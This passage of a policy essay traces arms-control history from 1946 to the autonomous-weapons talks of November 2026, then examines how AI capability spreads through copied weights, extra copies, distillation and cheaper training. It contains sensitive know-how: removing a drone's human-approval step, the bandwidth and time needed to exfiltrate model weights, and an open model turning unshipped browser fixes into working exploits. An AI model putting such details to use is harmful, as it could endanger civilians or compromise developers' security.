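Neither government wanted an agreement enough to take such risks. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet cables showing that he approved language on international inspection in November 1946, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were criticising its absence. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. According to *The Manhattan Project*, two senior American science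 advisers had warned in 1944 that the US lead would last three or four years at most, but many officials expected it to last well beyond 1949, when it ended. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that better drafting would probably not have prevented it.

### Bargaining with an enemy

By 1960 some American strategists had turned from asking how to abolish nuclear weapons to asking which ones made war more likely. In the best-known answer, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting the damage if it comes, and spending less on preparing for it. Rivals can bargain over these things without trusting each other or settling their quarrel.

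In Schelling and Halperin's view, arms control need not mean fewer arms. If both sides keep their bombers on open airfields, where a surprise attack would destroy them, each has a reason to strike first in a crisis and knows that the other does too. If both move their weapons to submarines that the enemy cannot find, that reason disappears, even if the number of warheads increases. They also counted informal arrangements as arms control, including those in which each side holds back for as long as the other does.

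Advocates of disarmament complained that this narrower aim accepted the arms race, and the growth of the two arsenals supports their complaint. Together they eventually passed 60,000 weapons, according to Kissinger and Allison in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). But the narrower aim gave the two governments something they could negotiate about, which the plans of 1946 had not.

### Jervis's four worlds

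Schelling and Halperin had explained why enemies might cooperate, and in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when they could risk doing so. He started from a simple game in which two states each choose whether to arm or hold back. Both do better if neither arms than if both do. But a state that holds back while its rival arms may lose everything, so it will hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same or could survive being wrong. Cooperation is therefore easier when states gain more from mutual restraint, gain less from cheating, and lose less if the other side cheats. Jervis argued that two features of weapons strongly affect these gains and losses.

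One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. Jervis measured this in two ways. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that can attack. If it needs less than a dollar, both states can be safe at once and an arms race between them tends to slow down. If it needs more, each can be safe only by being stronger than the other, so they cannot both be safe. The second is whether existing forces do better by striking first than by waiting. If they do, a crisis can become a war that neither side planned. Beliefs about which side has the advantage matter as much as the facts. In 1914 Europe's general staffs thought that attack had the advantage and hurried to mobilise, but were proved wrong by the trench warfare that followed.

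The other feature is whether weapons and postures that protect a state look different from those that threaten its neighbours. If they do, a peaceful government can make itself safe without frightening anyone, and a government that buys the threatening kind gives its plans away. The two features combine into four worlds:

| | Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Offensive and defensive arms look different |
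|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous world. States must arm heavily to be safe, and their arming looks like preparation for war. | Peaceful states can show what they are by what they buy, but aggression may succeed, so they must watch for it and react early. |
| **Defence has the advantage** | Arming still alarms the neighbours, but moderate forces are enough, so all can be fairly safe. Jervis thought that this came closest to most of history. | The safest world. States can protect themselves without threatening others, and an aggressor both reveals itself and will probably fail. |

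Jervis put nuclear weapons in the bottom row, even though nobody can shield a city from them, because the threat of retaliation protects a state as a defence would. As Morgenthau had argued, a state needs only enough weapons to retaliate after the worst possible attack, and Jervis added that it can keep that many cheaply however many missiles the attacker builds. This reverses the usual labels. Submarine missiles that are too inaccurate to hit silos count as defensive, because they are good only for retaliation. A shield over cities counts as offensive, because its owner might strike first and rely on the shield to stop the enemy's surviving missiles.

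Critics replied that few weapons are clearly offensive or defensive. A tank can lead an invasion or a counter-attack, and at the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932 governments tended to class as offensive whatever weapons their rivals relied on. It can also be hard to tell whether attack or defence has the advantage until a war has been fought. These objections are serious for anyone who wants to label a whole era, but they matter less for a single weapon with a known purpose. Jervis's argument also assumes that a government can see what its rival is buying, which was largely true of long-range missiles by the 1970s.

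### What the 1972 agreements counted

On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, the main results of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. Both governments feared the danger of a first strike, and they also feared that each new interceptor would lead the other side to add warheads to overwhelm it, which probably cost less than building the interceptor.

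The second agreement froze offensive launchers for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The ceilings at sea were 710 missile tubes for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

The two sides counted launchers, meaning missile silos and the launch tubes on submarines. Satellite photographs could show silos under construction and submarines in their shipyards, but not how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone or how many spare missiles were in a warehouse. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its launchers from them. No inspectors crossed a border, so the two sides largely avoided the problem of inspection, which had helped to defeat the plans of 1946.

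Counting launchers also left a large gap, because the freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which the two governments could not count. In 1970 the United States had begun to install missiles with three separately aimed warheads in silos that had held single-warhead missiles, and the Soviet Union followed. The number of long-range warheads rose steeply on both sides during the 1970s without breaching the freeze.

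The ABM Treaty survived a serious violation. It allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help to guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found a very large one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Moscow denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Because the radar took years to build and was visible from space, it gave Moscow no sudden advantage, and Washington had time to argue about it.

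At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two treaties that allowed inspections on each other's territory. The first, in 1987, required them to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The second, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991, cut long-range forces and counted each type of missile as carrying a set number of warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections that Stalin would have refused, and this change owed more to Soviet politics than to any advance in inspection methods.

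### A ban without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, six weeks before the Moscow summit. Its parties promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins except in types and amounts that peaceful or protective work could justify. The convention did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Trager (2022) explains in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they had, so checking compliance seemed less essential.

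The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. From the mid-1970s it hid much of the work inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and at its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

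The Soviet Union failed to hide a radar from American satellites, yet in the same years it hid an entire industry of germ weapons. Germ weapons were easier to hide mostly because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, inside an ordinary building. A state also does not need to keep much of the finished weapon, because it can grow a small seed culture into a large stock within months. Of the weapons that Cold War governments tried to limit, germ weapons came closest to being an expandable capability.

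Trager still thinks the convention mattered. Hardly any state now claims to possess biological weapons, and scientists cannot openly admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can know what governments would have built without the ban. The ban probably discouraged states that were only mildly interested, but it did not stop a great power determined to cheat.

### Why nobody used the bomb again

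Deterrence is the simplest explanation for why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Kissinger and Allison cite a 1962 American intelligence estimate that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. A president who believed that estimate would have had enough reason to hold back, even without a moral norm against using nuclear weapons.

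But deterrence explains less about wars against countries that could not retaliate. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald examined American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, and argued in a 1999 article and a later book that a "nuclear taboo" had developed, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons would be wrong as well as unwise. Some of her best evidence comes from people who disliked the taboo. The minutes of a 1953 National Security Council meeting record that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was already constraining them. By 1991, on her account, American leaders barely considered a nuclear strike on Iraq.

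Sceptics can explain each of these cases without a taboo. During the Korean War the United States still had few bombs, and China's ally, the Soviet Union, had some too. Vietnam's jungles offered poor targets, and conventional weapons were enough in the 1991 Gulf War. Presidents also had a selfish reason to avoid setting a precedent, since other states might then want their own bombs. In survey experiments published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would support a nuclear strike if it would work better than a conventional one. This finding weakens the claim that the public holds a deep taboo, though Tannenwald's evidence mostly concerns officials.

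Deterrence is probably enough to explain why the superpowers did not attack each other, while the taboo helps explain restraint in other cases. Historians cannot cleanly separate the two, because moral revulsion and the fear of retaliation developed together. Neither explanation requires anyone to count warheads, and a norm against using nuclear weapons needs no inspectors because everyone would know if a state had used one in war.

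### What past limits had in common

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre ask why some limits on weapons hold, using cases from medieval crossbow bans to the nuclear treaties. The Center for a New American Security published their longer treatment, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, in 2022. Lamberth and Scharre group the causes into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its horror, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of destabilising a crisis or a political order. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether each side can verify what the other does, and how many states have to agree.

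Military value usually matters most in whether restraint holds. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but governments have banned gas and kept the bomb because the bomb is more useful to them. The clarity of "no gas" helps explain why it did better than the rules requiring submarines to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Submarines that obeyed were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. Compliance can also fail by accident. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War until German crews hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed.

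The SALT agreements succeeded even though they had complicated rules, which usually fare badly. Lamberth and Scharre say this was because only two states had to agree, and because the rules governed what they built in peacetime rather than what they did in war. They found that an agreement's legal status mattered little and that the fear of reprisal mattered a great deal. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They treat the nuclear taboo as a rare exception to this pattern and think it may be fraying.

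These factors are more useful as a checklist than for making predictions. The horror a weapon provokes, for example, is supposed to explain why states ban it, but is hard to measure independently of the ban. CNAS concedes that it is not obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed, yet states have banned blinding lasers but not rifles.

Verification depends most on weapons being costly, slow to build and countable. Governments could check the 1972 limits by satellite because silos are few, large and fixed. Because construction was slow, a government would probably discover cheating before it had changed the balance, which in Jervis's terms makes being cheated survivable. High cost keeps down the number of states that must agree and gives them a reason to want a limit. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, wanted to avoid an expensive race in warships.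 A ceiling is clear only if the weapons can be counted, but a complete ban can be clear without counting. Compliance depends only partly on such weapons. A government can control a thousand silos more easily than a thousand bomber crews at night, but a badly written rule can be broken with either.

Horror at a weapon and fear of reprisal don't depend on its price or how quickly a factory can make it. They helped to prevent gas warfare between Britain and Germany in the Second World War, although neither country could inspect the other's stocks. But this restraint applied to the use of gas, not its production. The Biological Weapons Convention was the main Cold War attempt to stop states from building a weapon that was cheap, quick to make and easy to hide, and the Soviet Union violated it.

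## Rules for autonomous weapons, 2012 to November 2026

Governments first tried to restrain military AI by limiting weapons that pick their own targets once a person has activated them. They have discussed these weapons at meetings in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on an "instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Progress has been slow mainly because several leading military powers do not want binding rules. The proposed rules are also weaker in one way than the missile limits of 1972, because they concern what a weapon's software does, and its owner can change that without altering anything an inspector could see.

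### A directive and two open letters

On 19 November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the first public government policy on such weapons. The directive did not ban any of them. It let commanders use human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to handle, such as missile salvos, provided the weapons did not select people as targets. Most other autonomous weapons needed approval from senior officials. Engineers also had to retest weapons after software changes.

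The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, keeping the senior review and adding the department's ethical principles for AI. The Congressional Research Service still described that version as current policy in 2026. The directive limits what the United States builds and fields, but the Pentagon can withdraw it.

In July 2015 thousands of AI researchers, joined by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They worried mainly that such weapons would spread easily. They argued that every significant military power could mass-produce them because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need "no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials". The 1946 plan for controlling atomic energy had depended on the scarcity of uranium, but autonomous weapons required no similarly scarce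 material that could be controlled. The signatories were encouraged by the example of biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. The biological weapons ban was a weaker precedent than they implied, however, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing the ban in 1972.

In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies wrote to the United Nations with a similar warning. They asked its diplomats to find a way to protect everyone from autonomous weapons but did not propose a specific rule.

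### The Geneva talks and "meaningful human control"

The diplomats were working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons judged cruel or indiscriminate. Its parties add a protocol for each kind of weapon, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. They held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and then assigned the subject to a group of government experts, which first met in 2017.

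In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. One principle advised against describing the machines as if they were human. Accepting the principles required no state to give up anything, and in 2021 the parties could agree on little more than acknowledging them again, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. By then the group had considered four possible outcomes, which Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists: a binding treaty, a political declaration, a non-binding guide to existing law, and no new legal measures.

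Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaigners and many governments favour banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The ICRC has stressed that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the last expert session, the ICRC (2026) proposed restricting the others to targets that are "military objectives by nature". These include tanks and military radars, but not a house that soldiers are firing from, which is a target only because of how it is being used.

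The British group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and its vagueness probably helped it spread. It can mean that a person approves every strike, or that a commander who understands the weapon chooses the area, hours and type of target and then lets it run. A drone that circles for an hour looking for enemy radars would be illegal on the first reading and probably legal on the second. The United States has preferred its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and at one earlier session it joined Russia in objecting to references to human control as a critical issue, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*.

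From 2024 the experts worked on a single draft, which their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as they went. The July 2024 draft used "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) treated this as another way of saying meaningful human control. By the end of 2025 the wording was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to the experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). The same draft would have limited building as well as use, because states were to refrain from making, buying or stockpiling autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully.

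China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of autonomous weapons, while most states wanted to drop it, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Keeping the word may exclude weapons that destroy only equipment.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report describes the weapons, sets out restrictions on those that cannot comply with the law, and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped the references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable and reliable.

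After a decade of work, the parties also shared a phrase about control but still disagreed about whether a person must approve each attack. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### Declarations and votes elsewhere

The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Governments therefore looked for other places to act. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where the United States announced a Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy. The declaration is voluntary and covers much more than the Geneva talks, including software that only advises as well as weapons that choose targets. Governments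 that endorse it agree to review new systems for legality, test them, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The February text included a pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States left this out of the version that other states endorsed in November.

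The REAIM summits also produced voluntary texts, which the United States and China gradually stopped signing. In 2023 about 60 governments, including both, signed a "call to action". Israel attended without signing, and the hosts did not invite Russia. In Seoul in September 2024 about 60 governments endorsed a "blueprint for action", among them the United States but not China. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments attending signed. China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Their refusal is evidence against the view that such governments object only to legal obligations, because the Spanish text imposed none.

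Support was much wider in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and resolutions on such matters are not binding. According to the ICRC, 164 states backed the first resolution on autonomous weapons, proposed by Austria, in 2023. A second passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. A year later the Assembly passed a resolution asking the Geneva experts to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted against it, after voting for the first two. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved another resolution. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that, by the ICRC's count, 163 states support its call to negotiate an instrument.

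The Assembly also opened a discussion of military uses of AI beyond weapons, which would include targeting software such as Maven. States met in Geneva in June 2026 for three days of informal talks on these uses, the first under UN auspices. The United States did not attend, according to Klare (2026).

### The opponents' reasons

Russia was the most direct in opposing new rules. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate argued that existing law already covers weapons that use AI and that nobody had made a convincing case for new limits, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate also said that each state should decide for itself how to keep such weapons under human control.

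The ICRC replies that existing law does not provide all the answers. Whoever plans an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), so it is unclear how that person can make these judgements. This reply is convincing for a drone that searches a city for hours but weaker for a gun that defends a ship on the open sea for ten minutes, which is why the two-part proposal would treat the two weapons differently.

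The Russian delegate also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. They might, since a machine does not panic or take revenge, and a drone that reliably recognises tanks could be less destructive than an artillery barrage. But this depends on the weapon being reliable, and reliability was one of the subjects that disappeared from the September report.

The United States took a more accommodating tone. Its delegate praised the report and asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and with subgroups for legal and technical questions. India also wanted more time. It warned against stigmatising new technology and noted that states face different security conditions. Some of this is reasonable, because rules for machine learning are hard to write in five-day meetings. But the parties had been talking for 12 years, and Austria answered that another round of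 talks would not resolve the remaining disputes. In 2021 the United States had proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Governments that want better rules and governments that want none can both ask for more time, so it is hard to infer a government's aims from the request.

Campaigners think the treaty's opponents simply want to be free to build these weapons. Realists would expect this, and would add that the treaty's keenest supporters have little to lose, since few of them are leading makers of such weapons. Carr warned about states proclaiming universal principles that happen to suit them, and his warning applies to both camps.

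After the summit in Spain, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on the 2023 revision of the Pentagon directive, warned that multilateral talks may become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities", according to CIGI. A treaty would not cover most autonomous weapons if the states that make them did not join.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference every five years. At the sixth, in 2021, a majority wanted to open treaty negotiations, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel blocked them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a different result at the seventh, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, six weeks before the end of his term.

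Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in advance that the parties start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters).

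Estimates of support vary because they measure different commitments. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that had expressly backed moving to negotiations, 70 of them among the convention's 128 parties. The 163 states that supported the October resolution include many that had done no more than vote in New York. Even the lowest count was a majority of the parties, but the consensus rule meant that a majority could not open negotiations.

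The conference lost its first day to a procedural dispute. Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, so delegates had to continue in informal sessions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The ICRC and campaigners wanted negotiations to take one year, while the United States suggested five.

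The most detailed account of what followed comes from Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all the operative parts of the proposal as disputed. Friday's draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody could explain. During the night, the treaty's supporters made more concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and that presumption was then dropped.

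At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead, as the parties' 2021 mandate had, and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but by his own account the last refusals were Russian. Under the consensus rule, Russia's objection was enough to block the earlier text, so the United States apparently never had to say whether it would have accepted it.

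The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Under the new mandate, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Some reports, such as ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), described this as opening formal negotiations, a term Russia had refused. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that one diplomat from a country that wants new law called the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse. That assessment seems fair, because the parties now have an agreed set of elements and a date, neither of which they had in 2021,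 but any of them can still block a treaty in 2028.

Løvold and others want the treaty's supporters to negotiate among themselves outside the convention, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. South Africa, which supports negotiations, had advised against this in September because it wanted every major power to take part. The mine ban gives some support to each side. The mine treaty made a common weapon disreputable, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided they might need mines and withdrew.

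### A rule that a software update can break

If the great powers agreed to ban weapons that attack without human approval, each would want to know whether the others were complying, but inspecting the weapons would reveal very little. For example, an attack drone might carry a camera, a radio link, a warhead and a chip that runs a model for recognising vehicles. In its supervised form, the software marks a vehicle, sends the picture to an operator and attacks only if the operator approves. A programmer can make the drone unsupervised by removing the approval step, or by having the drone attack if it receives no reply within two seconds. The hardware stays the same, and an army could install the change on a thousand drones overnight.

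Armies have a strong motive to do this. Jamming cuts the radio link, and a drone that needs permission is useless without one.

The experts tried to deal with part of this problem in their description of the weapons. On 4 September their chair explained that whether a system fits the description depends on what it "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. A government therefore could not exempt a drone with an autonomous mode by promising to leave that mode off. But capability is hard to define because a software update can change it. If only the current software counts, a government could comply in peacetime and install an autonomous mode when a war begins. If possible updates count too, the description would cover almost any armed drone with a camera and a good chip, which few armies would accept.

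A duty to review each weapon again whenever its software changes would help. The Pentagon already requires new tests of its own weapons after such changes, and it can enforce this because it has access to their code. Internationally, the United States and France both listed the review of modified weapons among the questions the experts had not settled.

Foreign inspectors would need to see the code, and Turkey put on record that nothing in the experts' report should require a state to share it. This worry is sensible, since an enemy who has studied a targeting program may learn how to fool it. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with inspections in earlier arms control. Even a full inspection would establish only which software the drone was running that day, because a new program can be sent to it afterward. The negotiators of 1972 could rely on satellites because missile silos require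 construction that is visible from above.

Violations would also be much harder to notice than the use of a nuclear weapon. A vehicle hit by a drone looks the same whether or not a person was supervising the drone. In August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, according to Al-Monitor (2026). In November, campaigners said that armies had already deployed drones able to strike on their own. Both may be right, because public evidence often does not show how much a person was involved in an attack.

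Two proposals try to make limits on autonomous weapons easier to verify. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armed forces keep a sealed record of every attack, including the operator's commands, and lodge a short digital fingerprint of it with an international body. Investigators could later demand the record and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. The scheme would expose a government that changed its records afterwards, but not one that recorded false commands from the start. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a minimum size and explosive charge for autonomous weapons, to rule out swarms of tiny drones made to kill people. Inspectors could check these limits by measuring and weighing, but larger weapons would remain as hard to judge as before.

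## What can be copied and what stays scarce, 2018 to 2026

An armed force can copy a trained AI model in minutes, but not the chips that run it, the drones it steers or the staff who know when to disregard its output. A state can expand its AI capability cheaply by copying a model's weights, running more copies, imitating a rival's model or training an equally good model with less compute. In late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were a few months behind the best commercial ones on most measures. Chips, power and weapons take much longer to add, so AI is easier to expand in an intelligence centre than at the front.

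### Copying the weights

The time needed to copy a model's weights depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. A link of 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, moves one terabyte (8 trillion bits) in about 13 minutes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, most of which take up four bits each. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the file and measured it at 1.56 terabytes, which the same link could carry in 21 minutes.

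K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it, so nobody has to steal it. On 4 November Moonshot also published the weights of K3.1 Pro, an improved version of the same size. Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so users do not need American hardware.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a small version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to answer questions about military intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company could not enforce them in China. Days after the report, Meta gave US defence agencies permission to use Llama. The Chinese work was a research project, and there is no public evidence that troops relied on it.

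A developer can only partly remove a dangerous skill before publishing a model. Moonshot took cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on what its developer left out. Other open models are dangerous without further training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that users had not yet received and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

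Copying a secret model is harder, because a rival first has to get access to the file. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, a file the size of K3 would take about 35 hours to transfer, which gives a security team time to notice. But the file fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and nobody can recall it once it is out. In February 2023 Meta released the first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it publicly.

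### Running more copies

A copied file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips. K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at each step, but the chips must keep all of them in fast memory because any may be needed next. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by vLLM, a free program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs 16 of the slightly older B200. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100 chips, which are older still, at a rent of $64 an hour, and it was answering questions eleven minutes after the software started. An army that already had the chips could therefore receive the file and have a new copy working in about half an hour. At Hyperstack's price, running that copy continuously would cost about $560,000 a year.

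At eight chips per copy, a cluster of 10,000 of the newest chips could run 1,250 copies, each of which can work on many requests at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide for engineers, includes one set-up in which 16 chips handle up to 56 requests at the same time. At that rate, 10,000 chips would handle about 35,000 requests, and running all of the Pentagon's 100,000 agents simultaneously on a model like K3 would take nearly 29,000 chips. But many of those agents are probably idle at any moment, and simpler ones can run on smaller models.

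Power also limits how many copies can run. CoreWeave, also a cloud company, fits up to nine copies of K3 into a rack of 72 chips, which draws about 140 kilowatts before cooling. One of the one-megawatt units that Stanley wants to put on trucks and ships could power about six racks, or 54 copies, and a 100-megawatt national centre could power about 5,400 copies. These are upper limits, because vLLM recommends spreading heavy traffic over several servers.

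The same chips also do more work each year as software improves. vLLM's engineers raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens (pieces of words) per second by having a small model guess the next few tokens and K3 check all the guesses in one pass. Over three years, the price of output as good as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. But if all the chips are busy, a commander who wants twice as many AI analysts tonight still has to take chips from another job.

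### Imitating a rival's model

A developer who cannot get the weights of a rival's model can still learn from its answers. In distillation, the developer sends that model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports that, less than a week after Moonshot introduced K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission, and hinted at sanctions. It is unclear how much K3 owes to distillation. Because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, American developers generally object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service, which are weak protection against a foreign army.

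Developers also learn from what their rivals publish. K3 uses LatentMoE, a technique from Nvidia that reduces the data its chips have to exchange. Moonshot in turn released code for another part of K3. An outside programmer made that code faster on H100 chips, and within a day vLLM's engineers had tested the improvement and added it to their program.

Imitation seems to work better on tests than on new problems. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. The longer lag is probably the better guide for an army, since its problems do not appear in any public test.

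### Training for less

The compute needed to train a model of a given quality falls every year because researchers find better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If that is right, training a model that takes six months on a cluster now would take one month on the same cluster a year from now, and about five days the year after.

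Leading models already take less compute to train than people generally think. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models to the government at the 10^26 level. The cluster of 10,000 chips described above could perform that many operations in about four months at 40 percent of its top speed. The failed experiments that precede a successful run would require additional compute.

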